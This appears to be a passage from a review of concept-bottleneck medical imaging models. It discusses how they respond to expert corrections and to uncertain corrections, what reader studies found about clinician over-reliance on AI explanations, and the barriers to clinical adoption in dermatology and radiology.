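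Even an expert's correct answer can make a prediction worse, which has led researchers to train models to reduce this harm. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, point out that a model can achieve low harm by barely responding to corrections. Their accounting is:

loss after correction = loss before correction + harm − useful gain

Harm is the average increase in the loss after corrections, counting cases that improve as zero. Useful gain is the average decrease, counting cases that get worse as zero. Suppose harm is 0.05 and useful gain is 0.20, so corrections reduce the loss by 0.15 on average. A model that responds half as strongly might have a harm of 0.025 and a gain of 0.10. It looks twice as safe, but corrections reduce its loss by only 0.075.

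Lai and colleagues compared a model trained on the average result of possible corrections with one trained on the worst result, using three sets of breast ultrasound images with BI-RADS labels from two readers and a senior adjudicator. When both started from the same predictions, worst-case training reduced the harm from corrections but lost more useful gain in all 21 comparisons. A hospital that chose a model for its low harm from corrections could therefore get the one that makes least use of its radiologists' knowledge.

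### When the person correcting is unsure

Clinicians are sometimes uncertain, and most models handle that poorly. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023), Collins, Raman and colleagues simulated uncertain corrections on CheXpert chest x-rays, where the task was to predict "no finding" from 13 other labels. A setting δ controlled the uncertainty. With δ = 0.4, a present concept received a random value between 0.6 and 1 instead of 1, and an absent one received a random value between 0 and 0.4 instead of 0.

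Corrections became much less useful as uncertainty (δ) increased, and even low uncertainty had a noticeable effect. Training the model on uncertain labels helped, but too much uncertainty in those labels made the model worse.

CheXpert also marks about 5% of its labels as uncertain. Entering these as 0 reduced the benefit of corrections, because the model could no longer distinguish "uncertain" from "absent". Any value above 0 worked better. An interface for radiologists should therefore offer "not sure" as a separate answer. However, CheXpert's uncertain labels are an imperfect measure of doctors' uncertainty, since some reflect the difficulty of extracting findings from reports.

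The human answers in the study came from 89 crowdworkers, who each gave probabilities for 28 groups of attributes in two bird photographs. On average, they set small probabilities too low and large ones too high. Some of their answers corrected wrong predictions, but others made correct predictions wrong. Even when a program used the true species to put the most helpful answers first, the last few answers reduced accuracy.

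Words such as "probably" also have to be converted into numbers, and Collins and colleagues found that the choice of number could change the model's accuracy dramatically. Clinicians would probably label familiar findings better than crowdworkers label birds, but they too would need a way to express doubt, and the model would have to interpret it correctly. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) examines how a model can learn when to hand a concept to an expert who may be wrong.

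### Good reasons for a wrong diagnosis

A plausible list of findings can make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. Asking experts whether explanations look right does not test for this. For example, two radiologists agreed that Yang and colleagues' heat maps highlighted the intended concepts in placenta and breast scans, but they did not use the maps to make diagnoses. In the MedCBR study, a radiologist gave the highest ratings to explanations from a model that missed more than half of the cancers.

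Studies of other kinds of explanation give reason for concern. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) simulated clinical decision support with clinical experts and found that written explanations led to severe over-reliance, although they could help when combined with heat maps. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants given explanations followed more AI advice overall but did not become better at judging it. The share of correct advice they followed rose from 69.9% to 74.6%, while the share of wrong advice they overruled did not improve (40.0% without explanations, 37.7% with them).

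*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations reduced their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. The drop includes the harm done by the biased advice itself, so it does not show that the explanations reduced accuracy further. Expertise may offer some protection. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes an experiment on skin diagnosis in which lay people showed more automation bias (accepting a machine's advice too readily) and experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

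Supporters of concept models can reply that named findings are easier to check than a heat map or a fluent written explanation. A dermatologist who finds something suspicious in a highlighted area may assume that the AI detected it too, but if the AI reports white lines there, she can check whether they are present. *Fool Me Once?* gives this some support, because the explanations it tested were most useful when they and the advice were either both correct or both wrong. In a strict bottleneck, a false finding often causes the wrong diagnosis, so clinicians should be able to see the error in the reported findings.

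The 2024 melanoma study suggests three limits to this argument:

- **Disagreement between experts.** On a scale from 0 (no shared findings) to 1 (identical findings), pairs of clinicians who examined the same lesion averaged 0.28. The AI and the clinicians averaged 0.27. A dermatologist who can't see a reported finding therefore has little basis for deciding whether she or the AI is wrong.
- **Missed findings.** When the AI overlooks signs of a melanoma, the dermatologist has to find them without help from the explanation.
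- **Circular concepts.** The AI's most common reason for diagnosing a nevus was "melanoma simulator", meaning a harmless mole that looks like a melanoma, so the reason already contains the diagnosis.

Leakage adds another difficulty, because every finding on the list can be correct while other information in the scores drives the diagnosis.

### Barriers to clinical use

Borra and colleagues list hidden bias, poor performance across hospitals and a mismatch with clinical reasoning among the barriers to using AI in cancer imaging. They also raise accountability as a concern, because a doctor cannot justify or contest a recommendation she does not understand, and warn that a lack of documentation or human oversight may delay regulatory approval. They suggest that limited transparency may increase automation bias, but the reader studies do not show that adding explanations reduces it.

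A barrier specific to concept models is that doctors have to share the model's vocabulary. Dermatologists use both metaphorical and purely descriptive terms for the same patterns, and Chanda and colleagues warned in 2024 that choosing one set could alienate doctors who use the other.

Neither melanoma study tested its system in patient care. Half the lesions in each were melanomas, whereas most lesions in a clinic are clearly benign. The 2025 study also gave the dermatologists no information about the patients. Some of its images came from a prospectively collected dataset, but doctors were not using the AI to treat those patients. The researchers call for prospective studies in clinics.

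The closest prospective evidence is on melanoma AI without concept explanations. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* reports that an ensemble of networks outperformed dermatologists at several German centres. The study included few patients with dark skin and did not examine explanations or whether the AI changed how dermatologists managed their patients.
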